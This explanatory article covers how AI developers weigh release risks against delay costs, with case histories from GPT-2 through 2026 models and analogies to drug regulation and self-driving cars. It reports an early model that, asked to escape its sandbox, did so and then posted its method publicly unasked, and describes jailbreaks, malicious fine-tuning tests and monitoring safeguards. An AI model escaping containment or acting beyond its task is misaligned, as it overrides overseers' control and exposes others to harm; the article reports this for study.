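# Delaying AI releases on safety grounds: how developers weigh the risk of release against the cost of waiting

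## What is a safety objection to releasing an AI model?

A safety objection to releasing an AI model is a claim that the model should not be released yet, or not to everyone, because release would create an unacceptable risk of harm. Release means making the model available to people outside the company that trained it, through a product such as a chatbot, through an interface that lets programmers connect their own software to it (an API), or as files to download. After training a model, the company has to decide which outsiders may use it, on what terms and from what date. OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

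A developer can err by releasing a model that goes on to do serious harm, for instance by helping criminals break into a hospital's computers. It can also err by withholding a model that would have done far more good than harm. The maintainer of a widely used program, for example, might never learn of a flaw that the model would have found. The cost of delay is the benefits people miss because a model is released later than it could have been. No rule avoids both errors, since a company could be sure of avoiding the first only by never releasing anything, and the second only by releasing every model it trained. Better evidence about the model makes both errors less likely, but users have to wait while the developer gathers it.

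The harms behind a safety objection vary widely in severity. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lists deepfake images, disinformation and systems that work worse for some groups of people than for others among the things a developer should weigh. Large developers' policies for their most capable models address much more severe harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Both documents are safety frameworks, meaning published policies that set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it must do if it finds them. Companies revise these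 frameworks often. In August 2026 OpenAI was already preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### From open weights to a halt in training

A developer with doubts about a model has roughly seven courses open to it. The table runs from the least restrictive to the most.

| Choice | What the developer does | Can the developer reverse it? |
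|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Publishes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download | No; copies stay in circulation |
| General release with safeguards | Runs the model on servers it controls and lets the public use it, with filters and monitoring | Yes, by withdrawing access, though harm already done remains |
| Staged release | Releases in steps, to more users or with more capability each time, and looks for problems between steps | Yes, until a step includes the weights |
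| Trusted access | Opens the model, or its riskier abilities, to vetted users only | Yes, as long as those users hold no copy of the weights |
| Postponement | Keeps the model in-house until it has fixed a problem or learned more | Yes, at any time, but the lost time does not come back |
| Cancellation | Gives up the release of this model for good | Yes, while the weights exist, though a newer model may have overtaken it |
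| Halt to training | Stops developing the model any further | Yes; training can resume, again at the price of the lost time |

Publishing a model's weights, unlike more restricted forms of release, is irreversible. A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall copied weights, as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. People who download a model can also alter its protections. Commey assumes that skilled attackers will remove them, though protections left on by default may still deter casual misuse. A company that waits can still publish the weights later, when it knows more. The benefit of keeping that choice open is called option value, and it matters most when one of the choices is irreversible.

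Withdrawing a hosted model is also only a partial remedy. It stops new use, but it does not delete malicious programs that people have already written with the model, or undo a competitor's use of its answers to train another model.

Solaiman drew up a similar scale from systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022. It has six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through an API or the cloud, downloadable, and fully open. The more open a release is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study the system, and the harder it is for the developer to control the risks. A fully open release makes everything public, whereas a downloadable one usually includes the weights and the design but leaves out other parts, such as the training data. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adopts Solaiman's distinction between the two.

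Staged release is hard to place on any such scale because it describes a series of steps without specifying where they end. Each step may release a larger version of the model, admit more users, or make the model more open. One technical developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed starting with research papers and an outline of the design, then offering an API, and publishing the weights last. There is no standard interval between steps. Solaiman estimates that serious research into a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, often months and sometimes years.

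People with trusted access can let others in by sharing passwords or screens, and if they hold the model's weights they can pass those on too. Solaiman nevertheless considers gating access a useful barrier, and it works better when the model stays on the developer's servers. Researchers call that arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as giving people access to the model's abilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke permission. The drawbacks are that the provider may see what its users type, price or eligibility rules may shut people out, and the company that controls access gains power over everyone who wants it.

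A defender-first window is a temporary form of trusted access. Selected defenders, such as the makers of browsers and operating systems, get the model before the public does so that they can fix weaknesses. Developers can also combine the other choices. They commonly release a model to everyone but reserve its most dangerous abilities for users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

### Misuse, unauthorised actions and theft

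Which of these choices makes sense depends on the danger the objection raises. Three dangers come up often, and a remedy for one may not reduce another.

Misuse means that a person uses the model to do harm. OpenAI's examples are professional hackers who automate their attacks and terrorists who consult a model while developing a biological weapon. A company can limit what such people get from the model by training it to refuse harmful requests and hardening it against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around those refusals. It can also monitor conversations and ban offenders before they do much damage, or restrict access to people it has reason to trust. Withholding the model from the public also works, because it keeps the model from most would-be misusers, but it keeps it from legitimate users too.

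Vetting users does little to prevent unauthorised actions by the model itself, since the person who set the task may be entirely honest. Many current models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent may do something nobody asked for, such as using a password it came across or breaking into a neighbouring system to finish its job. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities, treats such actions as a route to harm separate from malicious use, and one that exists during internal development as much as after release. One remedy is alignment, the attempt to train a model so that it reliably does what its developers and users intend. Developers also guard against the possibility that alignment fails by confining the model to a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), giving it few permissions,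 having a second system monitor its reasoning and actions, and requiring human approval before risky steps.

Theft means copying the model's weights. The thief can then run the model on other machines, out of reach of the developer's filters, monitors and bans, and can retrain it to drop its refusals. Developers protect against this with ordinary computer security, including encryption, strict limits on which employees can reach the files, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and staff on call around the clock. Because a model can be stolen before anyone outside the company has used it, the risk of theft is by itself a weak argument for postponing a launch. It is a better argument for improving security, or for not training the model until security is good enough.

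The dangers overlap in places. A model that is good at hacking might get past the sandbox or the monitoring meant to contain it, and OpenAI warns in its framework that this could leave the company unable to keep track of all the other risks.

Delaying a release also doesn't restrict internal deployment, which is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the public has it. Engineers may already have been using an unreleased model for some time, for instance to write the company's code or run experiments for its successor. Anthropic sees a particular danger that a model widely used inside an AI company could tamper with the training of later models, or with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, sets out different protections for each stage. It emphasizes sandboxes during research,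 alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment.

### From ability to risk

A dangerous ability and a dangerous release are different things, and frameworks need several terms to get from one to the other.

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI can still release such a model, but must have sufficient protections in place first. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also requires protections during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

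Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model without changing what it is able to do, such as refusals, misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft. For example, a model may have learned enough microbiology to explain how to grow a pathogen, but a second program that reads the conversation can cut the answer off. However, OpenAI warns users that its extra checks can sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. The error of withholding something useful can therefore recur, on a smaller scale, after a model is released.

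Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it is never zero. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon. Of ten thousand attempts, a hundred get through, and the residual risk depends on how many of those the company catches by other means and what the people it misses can do with the answers. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which requires someone to judge what is sufficient.

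Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. If anyone can already download a model that writes effective fraudulent emails, a new model that writes them equally well adds little risk of fraud. The older model is then a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives a person roughly the ability that the withheld model would have given. Substitutes need to be checked separately for each ability. Commey notes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion autonomously.

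A model can have considerable residual risk but add little marginal risk if a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards. OpenAI measures its "High" biology threshold against the tools available in 2021, so the threshold stays the same when competitors release stronger models. Marginal risk, however, shrinks with every comparable release, so a developer could call each of its models a negligible addition while the total danger kept growing. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little marginal risk.

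### Who takes part in the decision

Testers, both employees and people from outside organisations, first try to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI therefore gives them a version that hardly ever refuses, along with the best supporting software available. It still treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

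A safety committee or a group of specialists then weighs the results against the planned safeguards. OpenAI's committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. A safety objection inside a company may therefore be a condition on release rather than a refusal.

Executives make the decision. At OpenAI, it belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who may accept the residual risk and may also decide without the committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a decision. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally learn that a risk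 report has been approved after the fact. However, both must explicitly approve the report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

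## Which models have been held back, and what came of it?

The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The cases span seven years, and over that time the feared harm changed from fake news to attacks on banks and power grids. The companies made these decisions themselves until June 2026, when the US government intervened twice.

### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 is far weaker than any model a developer would hesitate to release today, but when OpenAI announced it in February 2019, few people had seen a program write several coherent paragraphs on request. The company feared that the full model would make fake news cheap to produce, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May (355 million) and August (774 million), and the full model (1.5 billion) in November. Outside research partners helped study the model between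 releases, and OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, might still change its plans for the full model.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after announcing it, and published what it had learned in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the last increase in size added so little, OpenAI became more willing to release the full model. Less reassuringly, researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered this too low to rely on alone.

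OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords and the like) but had found no actual instances, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat. The full model was only then becoming public, so this finding applied mainly to the smaller versions. Although other groups had published larger language models since August, OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need past cases to learn from and had to start creating them.

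Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls the fear about GPT-2 overblown. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says the harms probably failed to appear partly because alternatives were already available, and notes that some researchers had called the episode a publicity stunt. Machine-written spam and fake articles did become common some years later, with much better models, so "overblown" seems a fairer description of the fear about GPT-2 than of the worry about text generators in general.

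### GPT-4, 2022–23

Most developers did not copy the staged release. According to The Decoder, the industry preferred to test a model, add safeguards and then release it. An early example is GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023. Its system card, a safety report published with the model, describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to get early versions to provide harmful help. OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse, and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content.

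Whether this counts as a delay is debatable. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, and any developer needs some time to turn a newly trained model into a product. The public also did not wait the full seven months, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on an early version of GPT-4 in February 2023.

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that five government-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as drafting phishing messages and debugging code. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave such groups only limited help beyond what existing tools offered.

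### OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI twice postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June Sam Altman, the chief executive, attributed the first delay to something "unexpected and quite amazing" rather than to safety concerns, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. In July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed the model again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". He gave no new date, but the model came out on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

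Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this method malicious fine-tuning, meaning further training aimed at harmful abilities. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles that security specialists use for practice. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both fields.

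The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download. They concluded that it might add slightly to those models' biological abilities but would not advance them substantially. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the retrained versions and agreed that they had not reached "High" in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity.

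These were the right tests for open weights, since testing the original model's refusals would reveal little about how a retrained copy behaves. But the tests used the training methods and software tools of 2025, and the weights will still be in circulation when better methods and tools exist. Because OpenAI cannot monitor downloaded copies, a lack of reported harm would also be weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a hosted model.

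### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was unlikely to damage the company's own systems before letting staff start using it on 24 February 2026. It had never before held such a review ahead of widespread internal use. On 7 April it announced that it would not make the model generally available.

The main reason was the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tests had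 run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into working attacks far more often than earlier models. The Decoder reports that it produced 181 working attacks in one test on the Firefox browser, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, produced two in several hundred attempts. Understanding AI points out that the test covered only one of Firefox's several layers of defence, so these attacks would not have taken over anyone's computer. Most of the attacks also relied on two bugs that Mozilla, the browser's maker, has since fixed.

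Another concern was what the model might do by accident. Researchers had asked an early version to try to escape from its sandbox and send a message to Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. Anthropic considered the final version better behaved than any earlier model, but still urged its partners not to use it where a reckless action would be hard to reverse. Understanding AI suggests that such incidents gave Anthropic another reason not to release the model to ordinary users, and that the company may also have lacked the computing power to serve them.

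Anthropic's own safety framework did not require this caution. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the decision not to release it generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In the same document, the company rates the catastrophic risks that the policy covers as low, and expects that the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would have stayed low even after a general release. Outsiders therefore had no published rule against which to check Anthropic's decision to withhold its most capable model, and the company could have reversed the decision without breaking one.

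### Who had access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the model first to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined at the launch: Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which run much of the world's cloud computing; Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom, which make devices or chips; Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, which sell networking or security products; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as scanning their own code and the open-source code they depend on.

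Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average slightly shorter than an English word). The company also donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software and promised a public report within 90 days. It set no date for a wider release, which would have to wait for safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards first on a less capable model.

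If press reports are right, the restrictions failed on the day of the announcement. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access that day. According to Fortune (2026), they were able to do so partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. The group reportedly used the model regularly for the next two weeks, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The group apparently did not copy the model's weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. However, Anthropic had chosen its partners for their ability to protect important software, and this did not prevent unauthorized access through a contractor.

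On 2 June the company announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, once they met its security requirements. Many were in industries that the first group barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

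### The safer version

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later, on 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5 to the public, with abilities of the same class as Mythos Preview and new safeguards.

The way the safeguards work helps reconcile the two statements. Anthropic had said it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, and it made Fable 5's strong but deliberately imprecise. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, monitor each conversation. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when they detect a request about hacking or almost anything to do with biology or chemistry, or signs that someone is collecting answers to train a competing model. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the blocked requests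 were harmless. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

Before the launch, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could break the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such methods, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

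The public waited nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview to get most of its abilities, or 15 weeks counting from the day Anthropic's staff began using an early version. The public still does not have access to the most dangerous abilities. The Glasswing partners moved to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without its cybersecurity safeguards. In December 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still described the latest version as available only to vetted organisations.

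### Government restrictions in June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

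Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The letter to Anthropic gave no details. Anthropic says the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic argued that the behaviour in Amazon's report added almost nothing to what people could already do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own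 evidence to check it against.

Anthropic also objected to the procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argues that it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It warns that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, nearly all new releases would stop.

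Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were known. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during routine programming work. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

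Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos, and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

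OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June. Twenty partners got access through Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. OpenAI stated in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI objected to government-controlled access as a long-term arrangement because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. But OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for a phased release, which was that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

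The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models further, and OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Whether it needed permission is in dispute. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that companies alone decide when to release, and cited a 2 June executive order that rules out compulsory licensing. But OpenAI had agreed to the request two weeks after Anthropic lost access to its market overnight, so it had reason to take even a voluntary process seriously.

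### What the outcomes can and cannot show

| Case | Stated reason | Length of delay | Who had access meanwhile | Evidence on the feared harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news and other misuse of generated text | 9 months | The public had smaller versions; research partners helped with the studies | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Safety testing and training to refuse | 7 months from the end of training | Testers and partners, then users of Bing | State-linked hackers used OpenAI's models, with limited benefit by its account |
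| gpt-oss, 2025 | More tests before an irreversible release | About 3 weeks | OpenAI and its testers | Below "High" in worst-case tests; later misuse is hard to trace |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | 9 weeks until Fable 5; full abilities still restricted | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more from June | The model found thousands of real flaws; unauthorised users reportedly did no hacking |
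| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government concern about jailbreaks | 19 days for Fable 5 | No outside customers at first, then over 100 US organisations with Mythos 5 | Weaker models could do the same, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government request over hacking ability | 13 days | A small group of partners | Found browser bugs in tests but built no complete attack |

If no harm follows a delay, the delay may have worked or the fear may have been mistaken, so the last column doesn't show whether the fears were mostly exaggerated.

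How much an observer should learn from that quiet depends on how well they think delays work. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 40% chance that a particular fear is justified, and that a delay prevents a justified harm nine times out of ten. For them, there is a 36% chance of a quiet release because the delay worked (0.4 × 0.9) and a 60% chance of one because there was nothing to fear. After a quiet release, the chance that the fear was justified is 36 out of 96, or 37.5%, so they should barely change their mind. Someone who also starts at 40% but thinks the delay is useless, and that a justified harm would occur nine times out of ten regardless, should lower their estimate to about 6% (4 out of 64).

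Harm after a release is also ambiguous evidence of whether a delay helped. The hacking groups that used OpenAI's models might have got more out of a GPT-4 released in August 2022 without the extra training, but OpenAI never released that version, so the two can't be compared.

The cases are also few, and they are the ones that companies or governments chose to make public. A table of them leaves out any dangerous model that a developer quietly dropped, and its entries are misleading where a developer blamed a safety problem on a late research result.

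A delay is better judged by what the developer did with the time and whether the result could have changed its decision. If OpenAI's retrained versions of gpt-oss had reached the "High" threshold, the company would have had grounds not to publish the weights. The GPT-2 delay produced useful studies but did little to make readers harder to fool. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had already fixed the flaws described above, so an attacker who later got hold of a comparable model could not use those flaws against updated machines.

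## What is lost while a model is held back?

Critics of delay argue that developers and officials give too little weight to what people lose by waiting. Their argument depends on the withheld model doing good, on that good being lost rather than just postponed, and on the loss being large enough to weigh against the risk. All three claims may be true for one use of a model but not for another.

When a developer holds back a model, people miss out on its improvements over the models they already have. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its customers could still use Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement they missed was very large for finding software flaws and probably small for drafting a letter.

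Delaying a model permanently loses some benefits and only postpones others. A patient who dies in March gains nothing from a treatment that arrives in June. A firm that automates its invoices in June instead of March loses three months of savings but still gets the savings after that. A mathematical proof is usually worth about as much in June as in March.

Suppose doctors would save 1,000 more lives a year with a new medical model than without any AI, and 900 more with the existing model. Delaying the new model by three months would then lead to 25 more deaths, rather than the 250 there would be if doctors had no AI in the meantime. Releasing the model later can't undo those deaths, and critics of delay ask why they should count for less than 25 deaths caused by a faulty model.

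### Drug lag and the fear of blame

Economists and doctors had a similar argument about medicines half a century ago. From 1938, American manufacturers had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market because she considered the testing inadequate. In 1962 Congress also required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked, gave the FDA control over trials on people, and removed the deadline for the agency's decisions.

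Critics soon complained of a "drug lag", meaning that useful drugs reached American patients late or not at all. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) illustrates the growing burden of proof with one company's applications, which grew from 27 pages for a drug in 1938 to about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what was lost because of the 1962 law. The number of new chemical entities (drugs based on a formula not sold before) fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To test whether the law caused the fall, Peltzman fitted a model to the years before it, using drug sales and spending on doctors to predict the number of new drugs. The model predicted about 41 a year without the law.

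Patients would have lost nothing if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors who had believed exaggerated advertising would prescribe a useless drug less once they had seen it fail. If the drugs of the early 1960s were useless, demand for them should have dropped within a few years, but it hardly did. He concluded that patients had lost far more by going without effective drugs than they had saved on ineffective ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

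That estimate left out drug safety, which thalidomide had made people worry about. Seidman reports that Peltzman also compared the harm from occasional disasters with the harm from delaying major cures, and suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting more risk. This comparison was highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the number of truly important new drugs had been roughly stable for 22 years. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that sales are a poor guide to a drug's medical value because doctors often prescribe badly. He challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist and that much of the loss consisted of drugs nobody had developed, but he mentioned two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol.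 Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

The pharmacologist William Wardell had stronger evidence because he compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States one by one. He found that British patients had gained from getting effective drugs sooner and had suffered little from extra side effects. The FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, which members of its staff blamed on one official who distrusted the drug companies. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier statements on the lag. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, a later report by government auditors, states that approval took 20 months on average and that some important drugs had been approved sooner abroad. The lag was real, although Peltzman's estimate of its cost is much less certain.

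Moving quickly can also have large benefits. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Covid was killing people every week and there was no older vaccine to use instead, so all three of the critics' claims held.

FDA officials had a personal reason to approve drugs slowly. Commissioner Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, said the agency could not find one congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. A patient injured by an approved drug can testify, but the family of someone who died because a drug was not approved may never learn that the drug existed. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for more evidence than patients would want.

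The officials who took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days in June 2026 were in a similar position, since they stood to be blamed for an attack but not for the work that users could not do without the model. This applies less to AI developers, who lose sales while they wait. AI models also differ from drugs because a drug mainly endangers the patient who takes it hoping to benefit, while a cyberattack carried out with a model may harm people who have never used the model.

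### Self-driving cars and the wait for near-perfect safety

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison in one respect, because their makers can keep improving the software after release. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, studied how much safer than human drivers the cars should be before the public may use them. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they built a computer model and compared 500 scenarios for how the cars might be introduced, adopted and improved. One policy allowed the cars to go on sale when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and two stricter policies required them to be 75% or 90% safer.

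Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in every combination of conditions the researchers explored in the long term. The difference could be thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

Self-driving cars would have to become much safer after release to save hundreds of thousands of lives. American road crashes killed more than 35,000 people in 2015, according to RAND's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017). At that rate, cars that stayed only 10% safer than human drivers would prevent about 3,500 deaths a year, or 105,000 in 30 years, even if they replaced every human driver immediately. In RAND's model, the cars become much safer sooner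 if people start using them sooner.

The study shows that waiting for near-perfection can be deadly, but it assumes the car is already safer than the driver it replaces. People usually disagree about whether a withheld AI model is safer than what it would replace. Safety is hard to establish even for cars. Earlier research found that proving it by test driving would take decades or longer, so a regulator might struggle to tell when a car had met a 10% rule.

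The kind of accident matters too. Cars crash one at a time, and a manufacturer can correct a fault after the first few crashes. But if a model helped someone create and spread a dangerous virus, the model's developer might find out too late to stop much of the harm.

### From faster cures to superintelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. If so, delaying that AI by a month could delay every resulting cure by a month, and patients would die in the meantime. But Amodei was describing AI that is smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields and runs in millions of copies. Even with such AI, he expected experiments and clinical trials to limit the pace.

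The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* considers much longer delays. It argues that advanced technology might support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and that each year of delay in developing it forfeits an enormous number of them. Yet Bostrom concluded that people who count all possible future lives should care more about safety than speed. The universe will remain usable for billions of years, so even a very long delay wastes only a small part of its potential, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

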